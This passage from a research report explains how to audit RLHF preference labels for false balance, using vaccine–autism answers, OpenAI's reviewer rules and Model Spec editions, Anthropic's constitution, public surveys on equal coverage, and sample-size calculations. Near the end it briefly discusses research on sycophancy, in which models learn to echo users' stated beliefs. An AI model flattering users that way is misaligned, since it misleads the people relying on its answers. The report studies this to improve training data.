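Comparing A with B tests whether annotators like an answer to mention both sides. Preferring B is harmless here, since B is a weight-of-evidence answer. Comparing B with C tests whether annotators will choose an answer that gives no verdict. Both answers describe the parents' suspicion in almost the same words, so a preference for C can't come from a wish to see it mentioned. Comparing A with C directly wouldn't separate these two preferences, since an annotator might choose C only because A ignores a common worry.

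Comparing A with D shows how many annotators reject the accepted answer, don't know it or aren't reading carefully, which helps explain a preference for C. If a group prefers C to B but rarely picks D over A, most of its members probably know the answer and still favour balance, as expected if they follow the balance norm. If many pick D, some may like C because it doesn't rule out their own belief. To find out which explanation fits each annotator, the auditor can ask for their own answer to each question at the end of the session, since asking at the start might influence their choices. The auditor should also tell annotators before they leave that D is false.

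### Matching everything else

The four answers match in length and formatting, but not perfectly in content. A's last sentence is less relevant to the question than B's, so annotators could prefer B for that reason alone. Testing a second version of A that replaces the doses with more detail about the studies would show whether this affects their preferences.

Tone is harder to match because a verdict makes an answer more direct. An auditor might ask annotators to rate accuracy, fairness and tone separately, but people may not keep such qualities apart. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants' ratings of AI answers on approval, bias, fairness and other qualities correlated strongly. Varying the tone is more reliable. The auditor can write a warm and a brisk version of both B and C, test every pairing of B with C, and check whether C keeps its advantage when B is the warmer answer.

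A language model can draft these versions to save time. Stray and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write their balanced answers, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. They then checked that the answers followed this format. The format suits the value questions they studied, but on a settled question it would produce something close to C. An auditor could therefore use it to draft C, then have an expert check the facts in all four answers.

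Two more sets of pairs serve as controls. In the first, both answers are B in different wording, so annotators should choose each about half the time. The second compares B and C again, but on open questions, where a firm verdict would be unjustified and C is the better answer. If annotators choose C 60% of the time on both settled and open questions, they like balance regardless of the evidence. If they choose it 20% of the time on settled questions and 90% on open ones, they are following the evidence well.

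Annotators should choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, because a coarse scale can hide small effects. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, an AI judge rated answers for false balance from 0 to 3 and gave nearly all of them scores close to the minimum. But when a judge compared pairs of answers from one of the chatbots, it found the answer to a strongly sceptical user more assertive than the answer to a neutral user 63.6% of the time. The order of the two answers should be random, and each annotator should see only one pair per question, since someone who has read all four answers can guess what the study is about.

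### How many comparisons the test needs

Even a small preference can matter. If 55% of annotators choose C over B, training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of C relative to B by about seven. A useful audit should therefore be able to tell 55% from 50%. The usual approximation for the number of independent comparisons is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no preference, and 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the study would detect a true 55% preference four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of an even choice, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The number rises steeply as the preference gets smaller:

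| True preference | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Each contrast needs its own 784 comparisons, so testing A against B, B against C and A against D takes 2,352. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups, such as annotators with different instructions, takes about 1,568 comparisons in each group.

These figures assume the comparisons are independent, but one annotator's choices tend to resemble each other. If each annotator makes m choices with correlation ρ between them, the auditor should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 choices each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so 784 comparisons become about 1,530, from 77 annotators. With the same correlation and four choices each, the number of answers each participant rated for Stray and colleagues, the total is about 900 but requires 226 annotators.

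Choices about the same question resemble each other too, so hiring more annotators can't fully make up for having too few questions. If that correlation is also 0.05, ten questions provide at most as much information about settled questions in general as 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent comparisons. That is enough to detect a 60% preference but not a 55% one, which takes 784. Reaching 784 would require at least 40 questions, even with unlimited annotators. With 100 questions, about 1,225 comparisons would be enough, before allowing for annotators who judge several pairs.

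## What annotators are told about balance

An annotator who chooses a falsely balanced answer may be following instructions. An instruction can also affect labels more than a habit does. If 60% of annotators choose the balanced answer out of habit, the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% choose it because a rule tells them to, the gap is about 2.2. A developer can also rewrite a rule more easily than it can change what people think is fair.

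### OpenAI's rules for reviewers in 2023

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how human reviewers rated possible ChatGPT answers. OpenAI gave them written guidelines and met with them weekly to answer questions. The guidance ranged from specific rules, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

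"Controversial" describes how much people argue about a topic, not how strong the evidence is. People do argue about vaccines and autism, so a reviewer could have read the rule as a reason to prefer answer C from the previous section to answer B. Answer C reports both views on the MMR vaccine and gives no verdict, while answer B describes the parents' suspicion but says that the vaccine doesn't cause autism.

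OpenAI also released an excerpt from the guidelines with a narrower rule for "culture war" topics. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that the excerpt named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, along with "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle". Neutrality is easy to defend on these topics because they are largely value questions. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice, which was for ChatGPT to offer to describe some people's viewpoints without siding with a party or judging a group as good or bad.

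In its one line on factual matters, the list advised reviewers to break "complex politically-loaded questions into simpler informational questions when possible". This is sensible, and an auditor would split a question about a carbon tax in a similar way. But the list didn't tell reviewers what to prefer when one of the simpler questions had a settled answer.

It also told them that if a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, ChatGPT should write one "without qualifiers". A reviewer who chose a one-sided essay in that case was following both the user's request and the rule. Auditors should therefore exclude requests for arguments from tests of false balance.

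OpenAI required neutrality, but its detailed rule covered conflicts of values. Only its broad rule could have required neutrality on settled questions, and the documents don't show how reviewers applied that rule.

### From reviewer guidelines to the Model Spec

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI intended the first draft (2024) partly as guidelines for the "data labelers" who produce RLHF data. OpenAI hadn't yet used the draft in that form, but parts of it came from documents the company had already used.

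Under the draft, a chatbot discussing a topic with several viewpoints should give the strongest reasoning behind each significant view, explain how much support each has, and not overemphasise opinions without substantial backing. A section on uncertainty ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An annotator who applied this ranking to the MMR question would choose B over C, because C gives no verdict.

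Another section, headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", still required the chatbot to present the facts while acknowledging that users can believe what they want. An answer can do both and follow the evidence, but an annotator who remembered only the heading might choose C.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. On a factual question such as whether the Earth is flat, the chatbot should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, although it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". An annotator who followed these rules would choose B.

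The wording still leaves gaps. The chatbot should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but acceptance and evidence can differ widely. If 40% of the public hold a belief that the evidence contradicts, the rule doesn't settle how much space that belief should get. Wikipedia's due-weight rule avoids this problem by relying on reliable sources instead of public opinion. The 2025 objectivity section also lacks the 2024 requirement to explain how much support each view has. An answer could give dissenters little space and still not mention that experts agree, which is the omission Merkley found in news coverage.

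The examples don't help much with difficult cases. OpenAI illustrates false neutrality with the questions of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. None of the section's examples is a scientific question that the evidence has settled but that remains politically disputed. An annotator has to decide alone whether to treat the question of whether vaccines cause autism like the flat Earth or like taxes on the wealthy, which the section treats as a topic for two-sided answers.

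Shorter summaries can omit the distinction. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, the goal "isn't to offer a single answer". Climate change fits that description, so an annotator working from the summary could choose C in good faith.

The same pair of MMR answers shows how much the wording matters:

| Rule | Answer it favours |
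|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: avoid taking a position on controversial topics | C, if the annotator considers the question controversial |
| OpenAI, 2024: explain the level of support for each view | B |
| OpenAI, 2024: don't try to change anyone's mind | B on a full reading, perhaps C on the heading alone |
| OpenAI, 2025: emphasise positions with the strongest scientific support | B |
| OpenAI, 2025 summary: help users explore multiple perspectives | C, if the annotator considers the question political |

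OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and drops most rules on style, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. The question about tall people has the same fault. Particular sentences may still have changed between editions, so an auditor of newer labels should check them against the new wording.

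OpenAI's Model Spec may not match what annotators read. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and notes that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The 2024 draft of the Spec is better evidence of what annotators were told, because OpenAI wrote it partly for them.

These documents also suggest that a journalistic norm could enter the data through the instructions, and so reach a reward model, even if no annotator holds it. Tuchman's account of balance as self-protection fits developers, who have to answer for what their chatbots say, better than it fits annotators. The Verge linked the release of the 2023 rules to right-wing complaints that ChatGPT had "gone woke", and OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the 2025 Spec. OpenAI also wrote there that its objectivity principle drew on frameworks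 that emphasise "fairness, balance, and the minimization of editorial bias". A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* described vague both-sidesism as common among institutions that don't want to look biased, and proposed separating empirical claims from value judgements instead.

### Anthropic's instructions

Anthropic gave annotators very little direction for an early dataset of human preferences, choosing "to largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). This makes the dataset a better place to look for annotators' own habits than one labelled under a neutrality rule. If its labels favour false balance, detailed instructions are unlikely to be the cause.

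Anthropic later had language models do some of the judging. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* contrasts OpenAI's plan for human labelers with Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles that a model applied when it compared answers. One principle was to choose the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as explaining that the model drew one principle at a time instead of weighing them all. A label could therefore depend on whether the model drew a principle about honesty or one about avoiding offence.

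Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution in January 2026. Under it, Claude should represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. That condition separates the MMR question from the abortion debate, though someone still has to judge whether a consensus exists. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules. Relying on character leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies the guidance.

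### Neutrality tests and government rules

Developers also publish tests of chatbots' political neutrality. A developer could change its annotators' instructions to get a good score on these tests.

Meta reported in April 2025 how often its Llama 4 models refused to answer questions on debated political and social topics, and how evenly those refusals were distributed. These measures can't detect false balance, because C isn't a refusal.

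In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It checked for five faults, including political opinions presented as the chatbot's own and one-sided coverage where several legitimate views exist. The word "legitimate" allows a clear answer to a settled question, provided the grader knows which questions are settled.

Anthropic's November 2025 test gave chatbots matching requests from opposite political sides and checked whether they helped both sides equally well. It also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Comparing matched requests works for questions about values but can fail on settled factual questions. If one user asks for evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism and another asks for evidence that it doesn't, an accurate chatbot will give the second user much more evidence.

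OpenAI's broader test of whether its models follow the Spec is too coarse to show whether they avoid false balance. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the document, fewer than three per part on average. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but a chatbot could score 89% and still give false balance on every settled question.

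The US government has set neutrality rules too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

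The order does separate facts from ideology, and its first principle favours B, but it doesn't establish who decides when reliable information is contradictory. The CDC's revised page on autism and vaccines conflicts with the WHO's review, so a cautious contractor might decide C is the safer answer to sell to a federal agency. The order governs purchases, so it would affect preference data only if developers responded by changing their instructions to annotators or their choice of labels.

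### When the instructions leave the choice to the annotator

No set of instructions can settle every comparison. Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom annotators have to decide which answer is better under a set of principles. For each pair of answers, they ask which one each principle favours. This produces three cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The principles determine the choice.
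- **Conflict:** two principles favour different answers. The annotator has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer. The annotator can choose on any grounds.

Suppose annotators are told to be accurate and to avoid taking sides. On the MMR question, accuracy favours B, but an annotator may think that avoiding sides favours C. The label then depends on which instruction the annotator puts first. If the instructions only told annotators to avoid taking sides, the consensus would favour C, and the developer would have asked for false balance.

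Buyl and colleagues tested the method on two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from a separate project and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs. When the principles agreed, the human label still contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the general preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness.

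That name is a little harsh. The annotators hadn't received those 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them, and some of the disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this compares it with its own judgements.

To see how annotators resolve conflicts, the paper calculates the supremacy of one principle over another:

supremacy of X over Y = pairs where the label agrees with X / pairs where X and Y favour different answers

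It then combines these results into a priority score for each principle, using the same sigmoid formula that turns rewards into probabilities. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories was among the highest-priority principles. This is only weak evidence against a general preference for false balance, because the prompts were about avoiding harm rather than settled scientific questions.

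For an audit of balance, the calculation has to separate settled questions from value questions. Imagine two groups of annotators who each judge 100 pairs of both kinds, with "give a clear answer" and "stay neutral" in conflict every time:

| | Neutrality wins on settled questions | Neutrality wins on value questions | Overall supremacy of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
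| Group 2 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

Group 1 roughly matches the guidance in the 2025 Model Spec, while Group 2 ignores what kind of question is being asked. The two groups can't be distinguished from the overall figure alone.

Buyl and colleagues also measured how often people and models ranked a pair of principles in opposite order. In Anthropic's data, the reward models they trained differed from the human labels on 14% and 21% of pairs. The chatbots trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before that training. The reward models therefore reproduced annotators' discretion fairly well, but the chatbots showed little sign of it.

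### A checklist for reading the instructions

Before blaming annotators for false balance, an auditor should read what they had in front of them:

1. **Get the right version.** Ask for the instructions in force when annotators made the labels, including examples, training quizzes and later clarifications. OpenAI's weekly meetings could have changed how reviewers read a rule without changing its text.
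2. **Find what triggers neutrality.** "Controversial", "sensitive" and "political" all cover some settled questions. "Questions that depend on values" is safer.
3. **Look for a separate rule on facts.** Check which rule wins when a question is both settled and politically disputed.
4. **Check how annotators should weigh views.** The standard might be evidence, agreement among experts or popularity with the public. Note any rule that mixes them.
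5. **Look for a required verdict.** A rule about proportionate space doesn't guarantee that the answer tells readers which side the evidence supports.
6. **Read the examples.** At least one should be a settled question that people still fight over. Examples about the flat Earth are too easy to show what annotators should do with vaccines.
7. **Check what annotators could do when unsure.** Record whether they could look up the answer, mark a tie or skip the question, and whether a supervisor could penalise them for seeming biased.
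8. **Apply the rules to real pairs.** Have two people independently record whether each rule favours B, C or neither on at least 20 settled questions, then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. If the rules agree on C, the developer ordered false balance. If they agree on B, a preference for C needs another explanation. If they conflict or favour neither, the annotators had discretion, and only an experiment that varies the instructions can separate the effect of the wording from that of their own norms.

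## The norms, politics and knowledge annotators bring

When instructions leave the choice open, annotators rely on what they already think. Some believe every side deserves a hearing, and others don't know whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Either could lead someone to choose answer C, which gives no verdict, over answer B, which says the vaccine doesn't cause autism.

### Who holds the balance norm

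Most Americans endorse the balance norm, which has less support among American journalists. In early 2022, 76% of US adults said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’*. Only 22% said not every side always deserves it, compared with 55% of the 11,889 journalists in a parallel survey. Support for equal coverage was higher among journalists with more than 20 years in the industry (49%) than among those with ten years or less (38%).

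"Journalistic norm" may therefore be a misleading name for what annotators bring. The public could have learned the rule from decades of news, or it could come from an everyday idea of fairness, such as hearing both people in a quarrel. Distrust may also play a part. Pew Research Center found that 84% of people with little or no trust in news organisations supported equal coverage, compared with 66% of those with a fair amount of trust or more. Someone who doesn't trust reporters to judge a dispute has a good reason to want to hear both sides, and might feel the same about a chatbot.

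The norm is common outside the United States too. In a 2021 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, 72% of respondents said it was better to give different views the same amount of time. Only 17% wanted less time for weaker arguments.

The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports newer figures on a slightly different question. In 2026, 45% of respondents across 48 markets preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, and 22% preferred sources that shared theirs. Respondents wanted much the same for other people, so the preference looks like a social norm as well as a personal taste. In seven markets, however, the most common preference was for sources that shared the respondent's view. Many of these were populous countries in the Global South, so it may matter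 where a developer recruits its annotators.

People can want a source without a point of view and still want it to say which claim is right. Most readers wouldn't call a reference book partisan for stating that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. The 2021 and 2022 surveys are therefore better evidence of attitudes toward equal coverage, despite their age.

### Exceptions for settled questions

Neither survey asked specifically about settled questions. Pew asked about news coverage in general, and the Reuters Institute asked about "social and political issues". The Reuters Institute's *Impartiality unpacked* (2021) accepts that people might have answered differently about vaccines, and describes focus groups and interviews with 52 people in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US that explored such cases.

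Many of them made exceptions. One American cited a burst dam that floods a valley, which has only one side to report. A Brazilian woman opposed giving anti-vaccination voices and vaccination campaigns equal space because the question had "already been proven". Others wanted fringe views aired so that people could see the evidence against them. B would satisfy most of these people, since it mentions the suspicion and answers it.

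Support for the exceptions was weaker when a settled question had become political. In a podcast about the study, one of the researchers said that some people wanted journalists to present the evidence on climate change and Covid vaccines but stay neutral, because those topics had become political. Reuters Institute staff had heard this especially about the United States. An annotator who thinks this way might treat the question about MMR like one about taxes.

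The Reuters Institute found that people on the left were more likely than people on the right to think news outlets should give weaker arguments less time. This was a minority view even on the American left, at 35%, compared with 5% on the American right. The gap was smaller in the UK (22% and 7%) and Germany (24% and 10%). These answers were about news outlets, though, and someone who wants equal time on television can still want a straight answer from a chatbot.

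### How people rated balanced AI answers

Stray and colleagues asked people to rate chatbot answers, a task closer to annotation. Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans. The team chose 20 policy issues and ten questions on each. Nearly all the questions came from Reddit posts, and their wording ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Every question had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different chatbots, and the team had GPT-5.4 write the other three, one for the policy, one against it and one balanced.

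Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The team converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The aim was to find the answer with "maximum equal approval". To do this, the team first discarded any answer that a rival beat with one side of the issue without doing worse with the other. The answers that remained form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, the team picked the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. These are the average approval scores for four of the eight types of answer:

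| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced answer had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type had it on more than three. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to dislike of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

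The balanced answers mostly won as compromises, so their wins don't show that people prefer balance. Conservatives gave their highest approval to the conservative argument on 17 of the 20 issues and to the balanced answer on one. Liberals gave theirs to the liberal argument on 14 issues and to the balanced answer on one. Similarly, in the earlier example of four answers about vaccines, the balanced answer came top on average although nobody ranked it first.

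Although the study left out settled questions, its figures suggest one way false balance could arise. On a settled question, an accurate answer agrees with some annotators and contradicts others. Suppose people reacted to it as they reacted to political arguments. Those who accept the settled answer would give B 0.06 more approval than C, and those who reject it would give B 0.21 less. If a share p of annotators accept it, the two answers tie when

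0.06p = 0.21(1 − p)

which gives p = 78%. With fewer believers than that, C would have the higher average approval, even if nobody held a balance norm.

This threshold is a rough guess. GPT wrote the one-sided answers as advocacy, so B might annoy people less than those answers did. Preference data also record choices rather than average ratings, and if everyone chose the answer they approved of more, B would win whenever believers were a majority. Still, the auditor needs to know how many annotators accept each settled answer.

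A few participants complained about false balance. Only 4% of balanced answers received a very low average rating (0.25 or less). GPT-5.4-mini sorted the comments on those answers and found complaints of false balance in 10% of them, compared with 6% for disliked default answers. The 10% amounts to roughly 15 comments in the whole study. Such complaints should be rare on value questions.

Stray and colleagues expect their approach to favour the truth on factual disputes, because people will object to misleading arguments, but they leave this for future research. Their rule for including positions is a reason to doubt it. They suggest including a position when enough people hold it, based on "representing people, not ideas", so the belief that vaccines cause autism could be included if it were popular enough. Mentioning the belief would be harmless, as in B, but their balanced format would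 produce something closer to C.

### Whether balance passes for accuracy

None of the seven statements asked whether an answer was accurate. Stray and colleagues expected people's judgements to overlap anyway, citing research on news credibility by Meyer (1988) and by Yale and colleagues (2015). In that research, ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and similar qualities reflected a single factor, which is an underlying score that statisticians infer from ratings that rise and fall together. If there is only one factor, a reader who finds a newspaper fair will probably also call it accurate.

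This could let false balance into preference data even when a developer asks for accuracy. An annotator might choose C because it sounds fair, while believing that it is the more accurate answer. Telling annotators to put accuracy first would then do little to prevent the problem.

However, a correlation doesn't show that making an answer more balanced makes it seem more accurate. Fair newspapers may really be more accurate, or readers may rate newspapers they agree with highly on everything. PARETO provides some support for the second explanation. Its participants rated balanced answers as less fair, by 2% or less, than answers that argued for the participants' own side. If "fair" partly means "agrees with me", annotators who know that vaccines don't cause autism should find B both fair and accurate.

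The comments also suggest that people can tell balance from accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini found these kinds of praise in comments on answers that participants rated highly:

| Praise | Default answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 66% |
| Factual accuracy | 24% | 13% |

If people had mistaken balance for accuracy, they should also have praised accuracy more often. The lack of an increase is weak evidence that they didn't make this mistake. The balanced answers had to cover both sides in 150 words, which left less room for facts, and people don't mention everything they notice.

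An auditor can test the idea more directly by asking one group which of B and C is more accurate and another group which is fairer. The groups should be separate because people who answer both questions may try to make their answers consistent. If C wins 70% of the choices about fairness but 25% of those about accuracy, annotators can tell the two apart. If it wins 60% of both, they are probably mistaking balance for accuracy. To measure perceived accuracy in more detail, the auditor could use the scale from *Measuring message credibility*, on which people rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text. The scale leaves out fairness.

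### Demographics and the politics of the annotator pool

Annotators' backgrounds affect some kinds of labels. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found differences between demographic groups in several tasks, including ratings of offensiveness and politeness. But judging whether a comment is offensive is quite different from choosing between two answers about a vaccine.

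PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with participants from many countries, is closer to the task. But Stray and colleagues point out that its participants wrote their own prompts, and that the dataset doesn't record their positions on political issues. If two groups rate answers differently, it may be because they asked about different things.

In PARETO, differences by age, sex, ethnicity, employment and student status were small and almost always statistically indistinguishable from zero. These groups may still want different kinds of answers. The figure for age, for example, measures whether older people approve more of AI answers in general. If they liked balanced answers more and one-sided answers less than younger people did, the two differences could cancel out. The analysis had no separate term for this, but one would be worth adding because Pew Research Center found that 81%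 of Americans aged 50 and over supported equal coverage, compared with 71% of those under 30.

Whether an answer matched a participant's own position mattered much more, as the approval scores show. Party labels are a poor substitute for asking about those positions, since most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues.

The pool of available workers can be politically lopsided. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and got too many liberals in their pilot studies. For the main study they set quotas of 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. The liberal and moderate quotas filled within days, but the team had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit enough conservatives. A developer that recruited on Prolific without quotas would probably get a liberal-leaning group.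 Companies that supply professional annotators may have a different mix, so an auditor should ask for the political breakdown.

A political imbalance among annotators would have little effect on how common the balance norm is. Pew found that 87% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported equal coverage, counting independents who lean towards each party. On those figures, support would be about 78% in an evenly split pool and 74% in a pool that was 70% Democratic. The imbalance could matter more because the parties hold different beliefs about the facts, especially on climate change, where they disagree about the science as well as the policy.

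### Labels that record no opinion

Some annotators may have no view on which answer is better. Political scientists call an answer from someone with no underlying opinion a "non-attitude". Converse described the problem in 1964 after finding that people often answered the same survey question differently at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels for AI answers are non-attitudes.

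The researchers found cases in PRISM where one person had scored identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44, or 57%, as non-attitudes. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

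The 57% rate of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 pairs that the team had already selected for being inconsistent, not to labels in general. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 pairs, although the team didn't classify the others in this way. People may also use a 100-point scale inconsistently and still be able to say which of two answers they prefer.

Another case is directly about balance. An annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem suitably balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. They classify this as a constructed preference, one formed on the spot. C could easily get similarly mixed scores.

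Random choices alone can't create a majority for C, because they pull the result towards 50%. An auditor can estimate how many there are by showing some pairs twice, with the order of the answers reversed. Suppose annotators choose at random on a share q of pairs and consistently on the rest. They will then contradict themselves on q/2 of the repeated pairs, and the preference among real opinions is

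(observed share − q/2) / (1 − q)

If 15% of choices change on the second showing, q is 30%. An observed 56% for C then implies 59% among annotators with an opinion.

This correction fails if people without an opinion follow a habit, such as choosing whichever answer sounds safer. Some evidence suggests that unstable judgements can be biased in one direction. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by screening for a type of person. Repeating pairs and offering a "no preference" button are more promising.

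### An experiment to separate the causes

Ordinary labels can't show why annotators chose C. An experiment can, if the auditor varies the instructions and the available information and measures the rest:

1. **Measure the norm first.** About a week before the task, ask people whether journalists should always give every side equal coverage, among unrelated questions. Then ask whether this applies when nearly all experts agree. Invite equal numbers who do and don't endorse equal coverage.
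2. **Randomise the instructions.** Tell one group to choose the better answer, a second to choose the answer that follows the evidence more closely, and a third to choose the answer that avoids taking sides.
3. **Randomise the information.** Give half of each group a short note before each pair on how far experts agree. Include some open questions, so that the notes don't always point to a firm verdict.
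4. **Collect the choices.** Show pairs like B and C on many settled questions, with a few pairs like A and D, where A is correct and D is false. Repeat some pairs later with the order reversed.
5. **Test knowledge last.** Ask annotators for their own answer to each question, how sure they are, and what they think most experts believe. Someone may know what experts say and still disagree.

The explanations predict different results:

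| Why annotators choose C | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Their instructions ask for it | C wins when the instruction is to avoid taking sides and loses under the other two, whatever annotators know or endorse |
| They hold a balance norm | Under the plain instruction, people who know and accept the right answer choose C more often if they endorse equal coverage |
| They don't know the answer | C is most popular among people who get the knowledge test wrong or are unsure, and the note on expert agreement sharply reduces its share |
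| They reject the accepted answer | C is most popular among people who give the opposite answer, who also tend to choose D over A, and the note changes little |
| They mistake balance for accuracy | People who know the answer choose C about as often when asked to follow the evidence as under the plain instruction |
| They have no opinion | Choices stay near 50% under every instruction and often change when a pair is repeated |

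The auditor can test whether the norm is specifically journalistic by showing the same answers to some annotators as short news items and to others as chatbot replies. If annotators are applying a rule about journalism, they should favor C more when it is presented as a news item, whereas a general idea of fairness should affect both groups about equally.

The evidence for the norm will be weaker than the evidence for the instructions, because the auditor can't randomise what people believe. Pew's figures suggest that people who endorse equal coverage will tend to be older, more Republican and less trusting of the news, so the auditor should compare them with people of similar age, politics, trust and knowledge who don't endorse equal coverage.

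The norm can also matter without giving C a majority. Suppose the plain instruction produced these invented results:

| Share choosing C | Endorse equal coverage | Don't endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 45% | 25% |
| Don't know the answer | 70% | 50% |

If 76% of annotators endorsed equal coverage and 80% of each group knew the answer, C would win 45% of choices overall, so an auditor who looked only for a majority would find nothing wrong. But if everyone chose like the annotators who don't endorse equal coverage, C would win only 30%. When these shares are converted to rewards, the norm cuts B's advantage from about 0.85 to 0.19.

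Detecting a ten-point difference between people who endorse equal coverage and people who don't takes about 392 independent comparisons from each group. Only 22% of Americans reject equal coverage, so without the screening in step 1, the auditor would need about 1,780 comparisons under the plain instruction to get 392 from people who reject it.

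## Auditing existing preference data

Researchers have published hundreds of thousands of preference labels, so an auditor can check these for a preference for balance before paying for new labels. The auditor can choose features in advance, such as politeness or truthfulness, score the answers on them and test whether the scores predict annotators' choices. Another method is to have software find the features. Studies of both kinds suggest that annotators dislike evasive answers and, on contentious topics, often like a neutral tone. But most of this evidence comes from questions without a correct answer, and none of it isolates false balance on settled questions.

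### Scoring features chosen in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the first approach to find out whether annotators reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each comparison gave a score of +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were similar. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

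P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)

Here φ is the score on a feature and α is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward.

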